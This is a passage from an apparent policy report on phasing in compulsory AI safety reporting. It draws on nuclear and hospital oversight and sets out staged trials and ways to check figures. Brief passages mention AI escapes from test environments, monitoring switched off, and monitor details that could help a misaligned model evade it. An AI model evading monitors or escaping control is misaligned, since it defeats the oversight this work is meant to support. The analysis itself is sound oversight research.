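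Submitting the indicators is still formally voluntary, but every plant does it. If the NRC loses confidence in a plant's figures, it declares the indicator invalid and sends inspectors to check what the indicator was meant to measure. This gives owners a reason to report carefully.

### Unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 hours

One of the simplest indicators counts a reactor's unplanned scrams (rapid shutdowns), whether automatic or started by operators by hand. The exposure is the number of hours the reactor was critical, meaning that it was sustaining a nuclear chain reaction.

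rate = (unplanned scrams in the last four quarters ÷ critical hours in those quarters) × 7,000

A reactor that runs at 80% of capacity for a year operates for about 7,000 hours, so the rate is roughly a yearly count. Three scrams in 7,000 hours give a rate of 3.0, which is green, while three in 6,000 hours give 3.5, which is white.

| Colour | Rate | What it means | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|---|
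| Green | Up to 3 | Normal performance | Baseline inspection only; the owner fixes any problems |
| White | Above 3, up to 6 | Outside the normal range, with little loss of safety margin | May increase oversight, for example with an extra inspection |
| Yellow | Above 6, up to 25 | Still acceptable, but with a significant loss of margin | Takes specific required actions |
| Red | Above 25 | Unacceptable loss of margin, though still short of undue risk to the public | Treats performance as unacceptable |

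The NRC assigns each plant to a column based on this colour and the plant's other results. Plants in the first column get baseline inspection. Those in the second and third get more scrutiny from the NRC's regional office, and headquarters becomes involved for those in the fourth and fifth, as Beyond Nuclear's *Reactor Performance* (2024) explains.

The NRC used two methods to set the thresholds. It set the green limit so that about 95% of plants would fall within it, based on each plant's highest recorded value. For yellow and red, it used computer models of a sample of plants to find how many scrams would raise the estimated yearly chance of core damage by 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, respectively. The red threshold works out at one scram every 12 days of operation, so in practice the green limit matters most. An AI regulator could copy the first method once it had a year or two of figures,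 but it could not yet copy the second, because nobody has a comparable model of how escapes from a test environment affect the chance of a catastrophe.

A rate can also be misleading when there is little exposure. One scram in 2,000 hours gives a rate of 3.5 per 7,000 hours, although a single event is weak evidence about a plant. The NRC's *RIS 00-021* (2000), which describes a variant of the indicator, shows no rate for a reactor with fewer than 2,400 critical hours.

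After 25 years, most plants get the same result, with 90 of the 95 reactors in the top category in 2025, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. In March 2026 the NRC voted for changes that, together with others made or proposed since 2025, reduce baseline inspection hours by 38%, as the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* reports. One NRC commissioner who supported the cut cited the falling number of indicators outside green, among other signs of improvement. Inspecting less when performance improves is reasonable, but the indicators stay accurate partly because inspectors check them, and the 1999 panel had insisted that this checking remain part of baseline inspection. The NRC has ordered a review of the changes' combined effect, which is due in December 2028.

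### Would counting manual shutdowns make operators hesitate?

Days before full use began in 2000, industry managers told the NRC that the indicator might be dangerous. An operator who sees a problem can shut the reactor down by hand, which is called a manual scram. If each manual scram counted against the plant, the operator might wait and hope the problem passed. A measure that counted every emergency pause of an AI model would create the same incentive to delay.

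The industry proposed counting "unplanned reactor shutdowns" instead. The count would include any shutdown that took no more than 15 minutes and was made in response to abnormal conditions, whatever method the operators used. The industry proposed a similar change to a second indicator, which counted scrams in which the plant also lost its normal way of removing heat. The NRC announced five criteria for judging the proposals and began a six-month pilot in October 2000. The owners of 21 reactors volunteered to take part.

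The pilot plants had eight scrams, and both versions of the main indicator counted all eight, but that was too few to show that the new version would rarely miss one. NRC staff reviewed the 92 scrams reported across the industry in 2000 and found 13, or 14%, that the new version would probably have missed (NRC, 2002). At that rate, there is about a 30% chance that a set of eight scrams would include none of the missed kind. A simple clarification would have captured six of the 13, but the working group could not find one for the other seven.

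The NRC kept the original indicator because it concluded that the replacement did nothing to resolve the concern about operators and would probably make unintended consequences more likely. But the pilot did improve the second indicator. Under a revised definition, it counted two losses of heat removal, close to the 2.4 expected from past data, while the existing guidance had counted neither.

But the pilot never tested whether counting manual scrams makes operators hesitate. The NRC continued to assess the pilot plants on the original indicator, so a manual scram counted against them as before. Eight scrams were also too few to reveal a change in behaviour. A better test would have tracked scrams across the whole industry for several years, to see whether manual ones became rarer and automatic ones more common after 2000. Training simulators could also have shown how quickly crews acted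 when they believed a scram would count.

The second indicator continued to cause trouble, and in 2007 the NRC replaced it with a count of scrams with complications, such as the loss of the main water supply to the reactor's cooling system. The industry now wants to abolish this count. Riti (2026), writing for the Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents plant owners, argues in *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper* that the main indicator already includes every such scram and that NRC inspectors follow up on each one. Four of the eight interpretation questions that plants have submitted since 2022 were about this measure.

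The ambiguity is a drawback, but the two indicators don't fully overlap. The newer one turns white when a plant has more than one complicated scram in a year. A plant with two such scrams in 7,000 hours would be white on the newer indicator and green on the main one.

### Replacing a weak measure of safety systems

The 1999 pilot also exposed flaws in an indicator that the NRC adopted anyway. The indicator measured the percentage of time a safety system, such as the emergency generators, was unavailable. When equipment failed a test, often nobody knew when it had broken, so the plant had to assume it had been out of order for half the time since it was last known to work. For a pump tested every 90 days, one failure added 1,080 hours of unavailability. Travers notes that such an entry could turn the indicator white or yellow for up to three years and hide smaller problems that came later.

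The NRC first let plants remove some of these hours from later reports, and then excluded many such failures altogether. This made the figure less erratic but left out real failures. The measure also used the same thresholds for all plants of a type, even though losing a given system is much more dangerous at some plants than at others.

After another pilot, the NRC and the industry adopted the Mitigating System Performance Index in April 2006. The index estimates how much equipment downtime and failure rates raise the yearly chance of core damage above an industry baseline. An increase of more than 1 in a million is rated white, more than 1 in 100,000 yellow, and more than 1 in 10,000 red.

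Suppose that two plants each lose a pump for 100 hours. The estimated risk rises by 0.2 in a million at the plant with several spare pumps and by 3 in a million at the plant with few. The old indicator would give both plants the same percentage, while the index rates the first green and the second white. However, outsiders can hardly check the index figure without a risk model. An AI regulator would face a similar choice in measuring how long a developer's monitoring was switched off, since an hour without monitoring matters far more when agents have internet access.

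### How a hospital measure becomes compulsory

New hospital measures usually start with an expert review, using the endorsement criteria described earlier. CMS can then introduce a measure in stages, although it doesn't always use every stage or follow the same order. CMS's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026), which summarises a rule issued that July, includes examples of each stage.

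| Stage | Example from the July 2026 rule |
|---|---|
| Confidential trial | For two years, hospitals privately see their readmission rates after sepsis and an estimate of the effect on their payments. The measure affects real payments from fiscal year 2030 |
| Voluntary reporting | Specialist cancer hospitals can choose whether to report two measures for 2030, and must report them from 2031 |
| Payment for reporting | Electronic measures of harm in hospital become compulsory after two years of reporting |
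| Publication | Results for those measures go into a data catalogue in the first compulsory year. They join the public comparison website and its star ratings in the second |
| Removal | CMS drops three measures of whether patients received treatment against blood clots |

Under payment for reporting, a hospital loses a quarter of its yearly payment increase if it fails to submit the required data. A hospital with bad results keeps the full increase as long as it reports them. This gives hospitals less reason to disguise poor results while CMS is still learning how a measure works in practice.

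Other programmes then tie money to the results themselves, sometimes years later. CMS has revised five measures of death rates, including those for heart attack and pneumonia patients. The new versions enter the reporting programme for fiscal year 2028 but don't affect performance payments until 2032.

Removing measures also lets CMS shift from measuring process to measuring outcomes. As it drops the three treatment measures, it is adding one that counts dangerous blood clots after surgery.

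### The hybrid measures

Two measures, one of patients who return to hospital within 30 days and one of deaths, took much longer than CMS had planned. These hybrid measures combine claims, the bills that hospitals already send to Medicare, with data from electronic health records. The readmission measure needs six vital signs and seven laboratory results for each patient, and the mortality measure needs four vital signs and six laboratory results, according to the eCQI Resource Center's *2026 Public Reporting Key Dates and Resources*. Hospitals must also send details that let CMS match each health record to the right claim.

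| Date or period | Step |
|---|---|
| 2018 | First voluntary collection of readmission data, covering six months |
| 2021 | CMS plans compulsory reporting and publication in 2025, with an effect on payment for fiscal year 2026 |
| July 2021 to June 2022 | Patients covered by a voluntary round on readmissions |
| July 2022 to June 2023 | Patients covered by a voluntary round on readmissions and deaths |
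| July 2024 | CMS proposes to keep the health-record data optional and publish 2025 results from claims alone |
| Fiscal year 2028 | Revised versions begin to count for payment |

In the voluntary rounds, many hospitals could send some data but not enough for a usable measure, which needs complete readings for most patients, correctly matched to their claims. Counting participants would have hidden this. In the round with results due in 2023, a hospital counted as participating if it had submitted clinical data on at least one patient's stay, according to the Quality Reporting Center (2023), a CMS contractor.

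Under CMS's original plan, described by the Quality Reporting Center (2021), hospitals would have lost money because of their record systems, whatever the quality of their care. The July 2024 proposal avoided this. Hospitals that volunteered would still get confidential reports that used their clinical data, so they could keep finding errors (Quality Reporting Center, 2024).

CMS then modified both measures, starting with the fiscal year 2028 payment decision, two years after the date in the 2021 plan (Quality Reporting Center, 2026). The new versions accept less complete data, which makes them feasible for more hospitals. But each missing reading weakens the reason for collecting health records.

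The July 2026 rule left both measures in the programme. Hospitals are now collecting data on patients discharged between July 2026 and June 2027. They must submit the data by 1 October 2027 and will see their results in spring 2028, according to CMS's *2028 Results Reporting Key Dates and Resources*.

### Adjusting for risk

The health-record data are there for risk adjustment, which allows for the fact that some hospitals treat sicker patients. In its simplest form,

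adjusted rate = (actual readmissions ÷ expected readmissions) × national rate

The expected number is how many readmissions an average hospital would have had with the same patients. CMS's statistical model is more elaborate but is based on the same idea. Suppose the national readmission rate is 15% and two hospitals each treat 1,000 patients.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual readmissions | 180 | 130 |
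| Expected readmissions | 200 | 100 |
| Unadjusted rate | 18% | 13% |
| Adjusted rate | 13.5% | 19.5% |

Hospital A looks worse until the calculation adjusts for its sicker patients. Claims show which other illnesses a patient has, and both the older measure and the hybrid one adjust for these, as the Quality Reporting Center (2018) explained. But a claim may not show how ill a patient with heart failure was on a particular day, whereas blood pressure and test results can.

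CMS uses readings from when the patient first arrives. A patient's condition two days later depends partly on the hospital's care, so adjusting for it would excuse a hospital that had made the patient worse.

AI developers would need some equivalent, since their models do different work. Suppose every company had 5 incidents per million simple tasks and 50 per million long tasks with internet access. A developer that ran 3 million simple tasks and 1 million long ones would have 65 incidents, or about 16 per million tasks. Another that ran 1 million simple tasks and 3 million long ones would have 155, or about 39 per million. The second developer's overall rate would be more than twice as high, although the two performed equally well on each kind of task.

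However, hospitals mostly have to treat the patients who arrive, while a developer decides what its agents may do. If a regulator adjusted for internet access, a company that gave its agents access they didn't need would look no worse. Adjusting for a model's capability would be a similar mistake, because developers also choose how capable a model to build and release. The public also bears the consequences of all 155 incidents, even if that number is typical for the work involved.

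A full statistical model would also be hard to build. CMS can estimate expected results using data from thousands of hospitals, but there are only a few frontier developers, so the largest would mostly be compared with itself. Publishing separate rates for a few kinds of task next to the unadjusted total would give readers most of the benefit and be much harder to dispute.

### What the trials tested and missed

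| Trial | Data collection | Thresholds | Side effects | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor pilot, 1999 | Tested. Accuracy fell short but improved | Partly tested, then revised with data from all plants | Noticed but not measured | Plants in serious trouble |
| Shutdown pilot, 2000–01 | Tested, with only eight scrams | None applied to the new versions | The reason for the trial, but the design could not detect them | How operators decide |
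| Hybrid voluntary rounds | Tested. Many hospitals sent incomplete data | Showed that the planned data standards were too strict | Not tested | Hospitals that did not volunteer |

Data collection was the easiest part to test, and each trial found problems with definitions or records that experts had not solved on paper. How regulators handled these problems depended on the consequences of an error. The NRC went ahead with inaccurate indicators because few errors changed its response and inspectors could check the figures. CMS had no such safeguard for the hybrid measures, and incomplete data would have cut a hospital's payments automatically, so delaying the requirement was the better choice.

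Side effects were the hardest to test, since people have little reason to change their behaviour in a trial without consequences. Even the 1999 pilot, which had consequences, produced only suspicions of side effects. Its indicator of unplanned power changes counts a power reduction only if it starts within 72 hours of the discovery of a problem, so an owner could keep a reduction out of the figures by waiting until the fourth day. Travers reports a perception that owners could manage the indicator in this way, and the NRC postponed the question until its review of the first year.

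The confidential trial of the sepsis measure comes closer to a solution. For two years, hospitals will see how much money their results would cost them without losing it. Some may start to change their behaviour, and CMS will be able to see whether fewer patients return because of better care or because hospitals have begun to record or admit them differently.

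## Planning the stages from trial to requirement for AI developers

AI developers have already taken part in one international trial of safety reporting. In 2023 the Group of Seven (G7) large democracies agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI as part of their Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP). They then asked the OECD to design a way for organisations to report how they follow the code.

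### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The OECD piloted a draft questionnaire with 20 organisations from ten countries from 9 July to 6 September 2024, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). G7 members saw the results 12 days after the pilot ended. The OECD then planned to reduce overlap with other frameworks, streamline the text, build an online form and create a brand for participants. None of these changes addressed whether a reader could compare two companies' answers.

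The framework opened in February 2025 with 39 questions under seven headings. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the 24 reports that organisations had submitted by late November. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one was mainly about models. Organisations described their testing programmes but rarely gave error rates or test scores, and most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned to do. These gaps arose partly because many questions covered only whether an organisation did something.

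Bogen and colleagues list Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and a South Korean preparatory school among the organisations that reported. Meta and xAI are not on the list. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that helped develop the framework submitted a report.

The OECD launched a second version on 28 May 2026, after another pilot. More than 50 organisations had pledged to use it. The OECD's list (2026) includes OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral but not Anthropic or Google. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* counts 31 reports from June to September, so many of these organisations had not yet reported. The deadline for inclusion in the OECD's next review has moved from 1 September 2026 to 15 January 2027.

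The new version has tick-box answers, which reviewers can count. For example, 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy AI agents, and 20 of those 26 report specific practices for identifying the risks, according to OECD's *Governing agentic AI*. This makes the reports easier to compare, but the answers record practices rather than outcomes, so a company whose agents broke into other people's systems could tick the same box as one whose agents never had. The OECD checks that every question has an answer and that links work, but it "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions", according to its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*.

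The OECD would find it hard to go much further while reporting is voluntary. When researchers presented a draft scoring system at a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025, several participants strongly objected that rankings would distort incentives and deter organisations, according to the OECD's *The HAIP Reporting Framework*. They may have been right about that system, but a voluntary trial is a poor way to test any comparison in which some participants expect to do badly.

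### Five stages

A regulator with legal powers can require every developer to take part. The plan below assumes a law that covers eight developers. The regulator would publish the pass marks for each stage before that stage begins, as the NRC did for its reactor pilot.

| Stage | Who takes part | Planned length | What the regulator learns | What moves the measure forward | What sends it back or ends it |
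|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Written definition | Regulator, developers' engineers, outside researchers | 3 months | Whether different people read the wording the same way | Two teams classify the same cases almost identically | Disagreement means a rewrite. Three failed versions end the attempt |
| 2. Confidential trial | All eight developers and a government team | Two quarters | Whether companies can produce the figure, what it costs, and whether it is related to safety | Nearly all report, independent calculations match, and better figures go with fewer problems | Ambiguous wording returns it to stage 1. No relation to safety in a large enough sample ends it |
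| 3. Published trial results | The same developers, and the public | Two quarters | How readers use the figure and how companies react to publication | The figure improves only where safety does | Signs of gaming mean a revision and another quarter. If that fails, the regulator drops it |
| 4. Requirement | All covered developers | Until a review changes it | Trends, and differences between developers | It stays in force while it passes each review | Persistent errors return it to stage 2 |
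| 5. Revision or removal | Regulator and outside researchers, after consulting developers | One month, at least once a year | Whether the figure still helps anyone decide anything | A revised version gets a one-quarter trial | The regulator removes it if developers no longer differ or the link with safety has gone |

A measure that misses a pass mark may only need more data. The Office for Statistics Regulation oversees British official statistics, and its guidance *Deciding when to stop using the label* gives the producer of a new statistic three options: publish it as an ordinary official statistic, stop producing it, or continue developing it and be clear about how much testing remains.

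The law should also set a date for the requirement to take effect, as the 1993 act did, and let the regulator postpone that date only if it publishes its reasons.

### One measure taken through the stages

Suppose the regulator wants to know what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviewed. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Stage | Test | Pass mark | First result | Later result |
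|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Agreement between two teams on 200 sample changes, corrected for chance | 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Confidential trial | Developers that report on time | 7 of 8 | 5 | 7 |
| Confidential trial | Developers whose figure is within 3 points of a government recalculation | 6 of 8 | 3 | 6 |
| Confidential trial | Serious defects in reviewed and unreviewed changes | Clearly fewer in reviewed changes | 4% and 9% | Not repeated |
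| Published trial | Serious defects in reviewed changes | No clear rise from 4% | 8% | 4.6% |
| Review two years later | Serious defects in reviewed and unreviewed changes | Clearly fewer in reviewed changes | 3.5% and 4% | Regulator replaces the measure |

The first draft of the definition counts a change as reviewed if a qualified person approved it before it took effect. Two teams apply this to the same 200 changes and agree on 156, or 78%. Some of that agreement is luck. If each team marks 70% of the changes as reviewed, they would agree on 58% by chance alone (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The usual correction is

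corrected agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

which gives (0.78 − 0.58) ÷ 0.42, or 0.48. Most of the disputes concern engineers who approved a change on an AI reviewer's advice without opening it. The second draft requires the expert to have opened the change, and the teams then agree on 186 of the 200.

In the first quarter of the confidential trial, one developer reports that experts reviewed 94% of its changes. A government team recalculates the figure from the raw logs and gets 61%. The developer's software had recorded an AI reviewer's approvals under the name of the engineer who started the reviewer. The measure's wording was clear, so the measure stays in stage 2 while the developer corrects its records. By the second quarter, the figures from six of the seven reporting developers are within 3 percentage points of the government's.

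The trial also has to show that review helps. Outside engineers examine 50 reviewed and 50 unreviewed changes from each of the seven developers, without knowing which are which. They find serious defects in 14 of the 350 reviewed changes and 32 of the 350 unreviewed ones. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 1.5 to 8.8 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the rates had been 8% and 9%, the interval would have run from about −3 to 5 points, and the regulator should have asked for a larger sample before deciding. The comparison may understate the benefit of review, because companies probably send their riskiest changes to experts. At half an hour per change, the examination takes 50 hours for each developer.

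Once the figures are public, the average review share at these seven developers rises from 73% to 86%. However, the median time spent on a review falls from 11 minutes to 5, and the outside engineers find twice as many defects in reviewed changes as before. The regulator sets a minimum review time based on the length of the change and starts publishing the defect rate next to the review share. After an extra quarter, the review share has fallen to 76% and the defect rate is close to its original level. Engineers could get around a minimum time by leaving a change open on their screens, so the regulator has to keep publishing the defect rate.

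The requirement begins 18 months after work on the definition started, three months later than planned. In the requirement's first year, a developer can be fined for a missing or knowingly false report but not for a low share.

Two years later, AI reviewers check every change before a person sees it, and human review no longer detectably reduces the number of defects. The regulator replaces the measure with the share of defects that no form of review caught. It keeps a human review figure only for changes to monitoring and to the training goals of new models, where an AI reviewer might be the source of the problem.

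### The objection from speed

The strongest practical objection to this plan is that AI will have changed before the plan is complete. Federal agencies' first compulsory reports were due more than six and a half years after Congress passed the 1993 act. METR estimated in November 2026 that the length of tasks AI models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would double about 22 times over the federal timetable. Even in 18 months, it would double five times, a 32-fold increase.

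Progress may also be accelerating. METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. However, Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally show much slower growth than benchmark trends suggest. Even if task length doubled only once a year, it would still grow about 100-fold over the federal timetable.

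Only some measures become obsolete as models improve. A hacking test can stop being useful within months, so 18 months of trials could take up most of that time. The law could instead require developers to run whichever capability tests the regulator currently lists, and the regulator could try out each new test on existing models in a few weeks. Definitions of expert review, incident counts and the division of compute remain usable as models improve, although the figures reported under them may become more or less important.

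Trials can also be shorter when data arrive quickly, so the number of events should determine their length. A developer that makes 10,000 pipeline changes a month could provide enough data for a first test in that month. If the whole industry has 40 escapes a year, a month would bring only three or four, too few to test a measure of incidents. The first Hiroshima pilot took two months and the framework opened five months later, so developers can evidently take part in a quick trial. However, they were answering questions about their practices, which is much easier than producing matching figures from different computer systems.

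Making the trial compulsory weakens the objection further, because the regulator starts receiving figures in the first quarter. It can investigate any worrying figures immediately, even if the public won't see them for another six months. Requirements to report urgent incidents can start without a trial.

Compulsory participation also removes the risk that only the most careful companies volunteer. In the invented trial, the seven companies' review shares might be 98%, 93%, 88%, 84%, 61%, 52% and 38%. If only the first four had volunteered, the average would have been 91% instead of 73%, and the regulator might have concluded that there was no problem to measure. It would also have tested the definition only on well-kept records. Nobody can tell from the Hiroshima reports whether the most careful companies were the ones that volunteered, because a company may stay away for reasons unrelated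 to safety, such as the cost or a dislike of international bodies. But Meta and xAI didn't submit reports, so the regulator can't use the Hiroshima reports to learn how a measure works at those companies.

### Publishing figures as provisional

A regulator can publish early figures without presenting them as settled. British statisticians label such figures "official statistics in development", a term that replaced "experimental statistics" in 2023. *How to interpret official statistics in development*, from the Office for National Statistics, explains that producers typically use the label while they are testing quality or new methods, or when the data cover only part of the subject. It warns readers that these figures may be more uncertain.

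NHS England uses the label for its count of patient safety incidents, which reached 804,069 in the first three months of 2026, according to the company Radar Healthcare (2026). The count is already useful for finding problems, but treating it as the true number of incidents assumes that staff record every one.

First figures under a new duty can change a great deal for reasons unrelated to safety. Awaab's Law, a recent British law, requires social landlords to deal with dangerous hazards in their homes. Inside Housing's *Reporting of emergency hazards rises sharply as Awaab’s Law takes effect* reports that the median number of emergency hazards rose from 6.3 per 1,000 homes in January 2026 to 35.8 in February. The data company Housemark attributed the rise to better reporting. The mean barely moved, from 47.3 to 48.9, because landlords differed so much in how they reported. Journalists could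 have reported an almost sixfold increase or hardly any change, depending on which average they used. AI incident counts will probably be just as unstable at first, because there are only eight companies to average.

The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Official Statistics in Development* requires even statistics with this label to represent their subject meaningfully and be good enough to use. The regulator also tells producers not to apply the label indefinitely or use it as a sign of poor quality. The invented review share would qualify for the label after the confidential trial, but not before it, when one company's figure was off by 33 points.

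A newspaper may drop the provisional label, which the British guidance can't prevent, and a company with a bad figure will suffer anyway. The regulator can limit the damage by giving each developer its own result a month before publication, so that it has time to find errors.

### The danger of requiring a measure too early

Some experts worry more about setting specific rules too soon. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) warn that such rules can quickly go out of date and encourage companies to tick boxes. They recommend that policymakers start mainly with broad principles, closely monitor how developers comply, and make the rules more specific over time, partly because they assume that regulators have limited expertise and information.

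METR's work shows how quickly a rule could have failed. The tasks behind its original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). A law passed in August 2025 could reasonably have prescribed those tasks, because GPT-5, then new, could manage only tasks that take people about three hours, by Lee's figures. Six months later, the law would have required developers to report figures as imprecise as the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6.

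An outdated measure wastes effort and can also be hard to drop, because companies build software and hire staff to produce it, and those with good results will defend it. But a regulator that collects only descriptions until it knows enough to write a definition may never find out which definitions work. A confidential trial gives it experience with real figures while mistakes are still easy to correct, which helps to provide the expertise that Schuett and colleagues think regulators lack.

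Legislators can reduce both dangers by writing the duty into law and letting an agency set and update the measure. For example, the law might require developers to report every quarter on human review of AI research, and let the agency define a review. California has only part of this arrangement, because a state agency recommends changes to SB 53's definitions every year but the legislature has to adopt them. ARI thinks California can manage this because it passes hundreds of bills a year, but that Congress can take years to amend a law even when members broadly agree. ARI therefore wants any federal law to let an agency adjust which incidents and safety information developers must report.

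Delegation can be slow. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis from the Institute for Security and Technology, cites a 2022 American law that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents. Four years later, "reportable incident" still had no settled definition. Federal agencies must normally publish a proposed rule, invite comments and give reasons for the final version. Khan argues that this openness makes it harder for companies to influence the rules privately and lets them plan ahead.

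Congress could get most of the benefits of both approaches by putting a simple definition in the law, to apply until the agency adopts a better one. It could also let the agency make routine changes, such as replacing a saturated test, after a 30-day comment period. The agency would still need to go through the full process to add a new measure or make the burden much heavier.

### What the federal proposals leave open

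OpenAI's blueprint for federal legislation, published on 2 June 2026, would require companies to evaluate models for risks such as hacking, loss of control and progress towards recursive self-improvement. It would also require public reports, yearly audits and incident reports. Khan notes in a commentary that the blueprint does not define "severe risk", the term on which several of the duties depend, and that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or self-improvement.

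OpenAI proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests AI models, develop the missing methods with developers and other experts. The blueprint sensibly recommends expanding CAISI's responsibilities gradually. Compulsory evaluations before release would begin once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, but the blueprint gives no test for this. Khan also warns that companies could shape the methods used to judge them. Developers' engineers have to take part because they know the systems best, but the regulator should set the pass marks and have its own staff repeat the calculations.

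Anthropic's proposal, which followed eight days later, would let the government block or reverse the deployment of models that failed its tests, whereas OpenAI's evaluator could only recommend changes. Reliable measures matter even more under Anthropic's plan, because an unreliable test could keep a safe product off the market or let a dangerous one through.

Advocates have come closer to specifying figures. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes that developers file confidential quarterly reports on how far AI has automated their research. The reports would give the share of compute devoted to autonomous work and the share of autonomous outputs that a human examined. Developers would also have to report any major change between filings within four business days. The law would set the broad categories, and an agency would write the measurement rules.

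This is a good division of labour, but it leaves nearly all the hard work to the agency. Suppose an AI agent runs an experiment, makes 40 code changes and writes a report, and a researcher reads only the report. If each change and the report count as separate outputs, a human examined one of 41, or 2.4%. If the whole experiment is one output, the company might report 100%. ARI adds conditions for meaningful oversight, such as whether people receive more AI output than they can properly assess, but doesn't say how to turn them into a number.

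Under ARI's staged plan for introducing private auditors, the government would do all the examinations at first. Auditors would take on work in each risk area only after an official had certified, against fixed criteria, that enough of them were qualified. ARI describes no comparable test for the measures companies report, but one would be easy to add. Each figure would become compulsory in its final form only after different people had calculated it and got nearly the same answer.

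The order of events matters most where a federal law would override state laws, as OpenAI proposes. Khan points out that Congress could end state requirements years before the federal methods were ready, leaving neither in effect. ARI would avoid much of this gap by letting federal compliance replace a state duty only where the federal duty covers the same conduct and is at least as protective. For reporting, Congress could make this condition more precise by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement had passed its trial.

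## Checking reported figures and detecting manipulation

Even after a measure has passed its trial, each company calculates its own figure and reports it to the regulator. Whether anyone notices a wrong figure depends partly on who can see it.

### Who receives what

Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose that developers report current training runs and other development work only to governments. Information about risks, harms and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers that submit their own reports. They acknowledge that the two categories overlap, because a technique for making a model behave well is both a safeguard and a commercial asset. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers publish high-level summaries and give sensitive details to regulators and trusted third parties. Developers could release some of those details after a short delay.

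The five measures suggested earlier for a first requirement could be divided along these lines.

| Measure | What the regulator gets | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents and monitored activity | A record of each incident, with logs | Each developer's count by severity, with its coverage |
| Response times | Start, detection and end of each incident | Each developer's median and slowest tenth |
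| Expert review of pipeline changes | The sampled changes and the second reviewer's notes | Each developer's review share and defect rate |
| Division of compute | Each developer's full breakdown | An industry total |
| Dangerous capability scores | Scores and test conditions for internal models | The scores, after a fixed delay |

An industry total keeps a company's own figure confidential only if several companies of similar size contribute to it. Suppose AI research agents use 100 units of compute across the industry, of which company A uses 50 and company B uses 30. B can subtract its own 30, guess that the smaller companies use about 20 between them, and estimate that A uses about 50. Because there are so few frontier developers, a regulator may have to publish only a rough range, or nothing.

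Companies have good reasons to keep some information private. Details of a monitoring system could help attackers or a misaligned model evade it. Charnock and colleagues add that if one company publicly reported a large shift of compute to internal use, its competitors might speed up their own AI research.

When reported figures are kept secret, nobody outside the regulator can find mistakes in them. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein, who works at METR, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. His findings support giving experts access, which doesn't require publishing everything. But publication also lets critics whom neither the company nor the regulator would have chosen examine the figures.

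California and New York require developers to publish their plans, but both states keep most later reports confidential. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risk from the state's public records law. State officials may pass incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, federal authorities and other state agencies. Developers may redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must explain each redaction as far as those concerns allow and keep the unredacted text for five years, but the act doesn't assign anyone to check whether the redactions were justified.

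New York's rules are similar, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). From January 2028, the state's financial regulator will send the governor and legislative leaders a yearly report with anonymised totals. Unlike the California office, the regulator has broad power to write rules, so it may be able to specify the figures developers submit.

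It makes sense to keep the description of an unrepaired weakness confidential. Withholding a count of incidents by severity is harder to justify, because customers could learn a good deal from it with very little benefit to attackers.

### Penalties, insiders and raw records

California forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it. The maximum fine for a violation, $1 million, applies only to large developers and is less than 0.2% of their yearly revenue. The law also exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that undercounted incidents under a vague definition could claim this exemption, so a precise definition makes the penalty easier to enforce.

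Losing permission to operate can hurt a company much more than a fine. In October 2023, a driverless car owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco after another car had hit her. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits, partly because it believed Cruise had misrepresented safety information. A year later, Cruise admitted filing a false report with federal investigators and agreed to pay $500,000, a small sum compared with the cost of stopping its service. Under SB 53, California has no comparable permit to suspend.

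Employees may know things an outside check would miss, such as incidents that managers told staff not to record. SB 53 protects staff responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation or a serious danger. Large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel for reports and monthly updates on any investigation. An engineer who works on compute accounts and notices a false quarterly figure would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law instead. The experts who advised the governor in November want to extend the AI protections to contractors and former employees, CalMatters reports.

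The most direct check is to recalculate a figure from the developer's records. SB 53 does not expressly give the Office of Emergency Services the power to inspect a developer's logs, so a law that requires common figures should include that power.

Inspectors should sample the events that a company considered and rejected, rather than sampling tasks at random. If there are 25 incidents per million tasks, a random sample of 300 tasks has less than a 1% chance of containing even one. Suppose a company's monitors raised 2,000 alerts, and the company counted 40 as incidents and dismissed the other 1,960. Inspectors reread 200 of the dismissed alerts and find that four, or 2%, should have counted. That rate implies about 39 missing incidents, which would nearly double the total. The 95% interval runs from about 11 to 99, so the inspectors can be confident that the company's count is too low, but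 they can't say precisely by how much.

Recalculation also depends on accurate and complete logs. A regulator could make developers deposit a daily cryptographic fingerprint of their logs, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the file. The fingerprint would reveal later editing, but not activity that the developer never logged.

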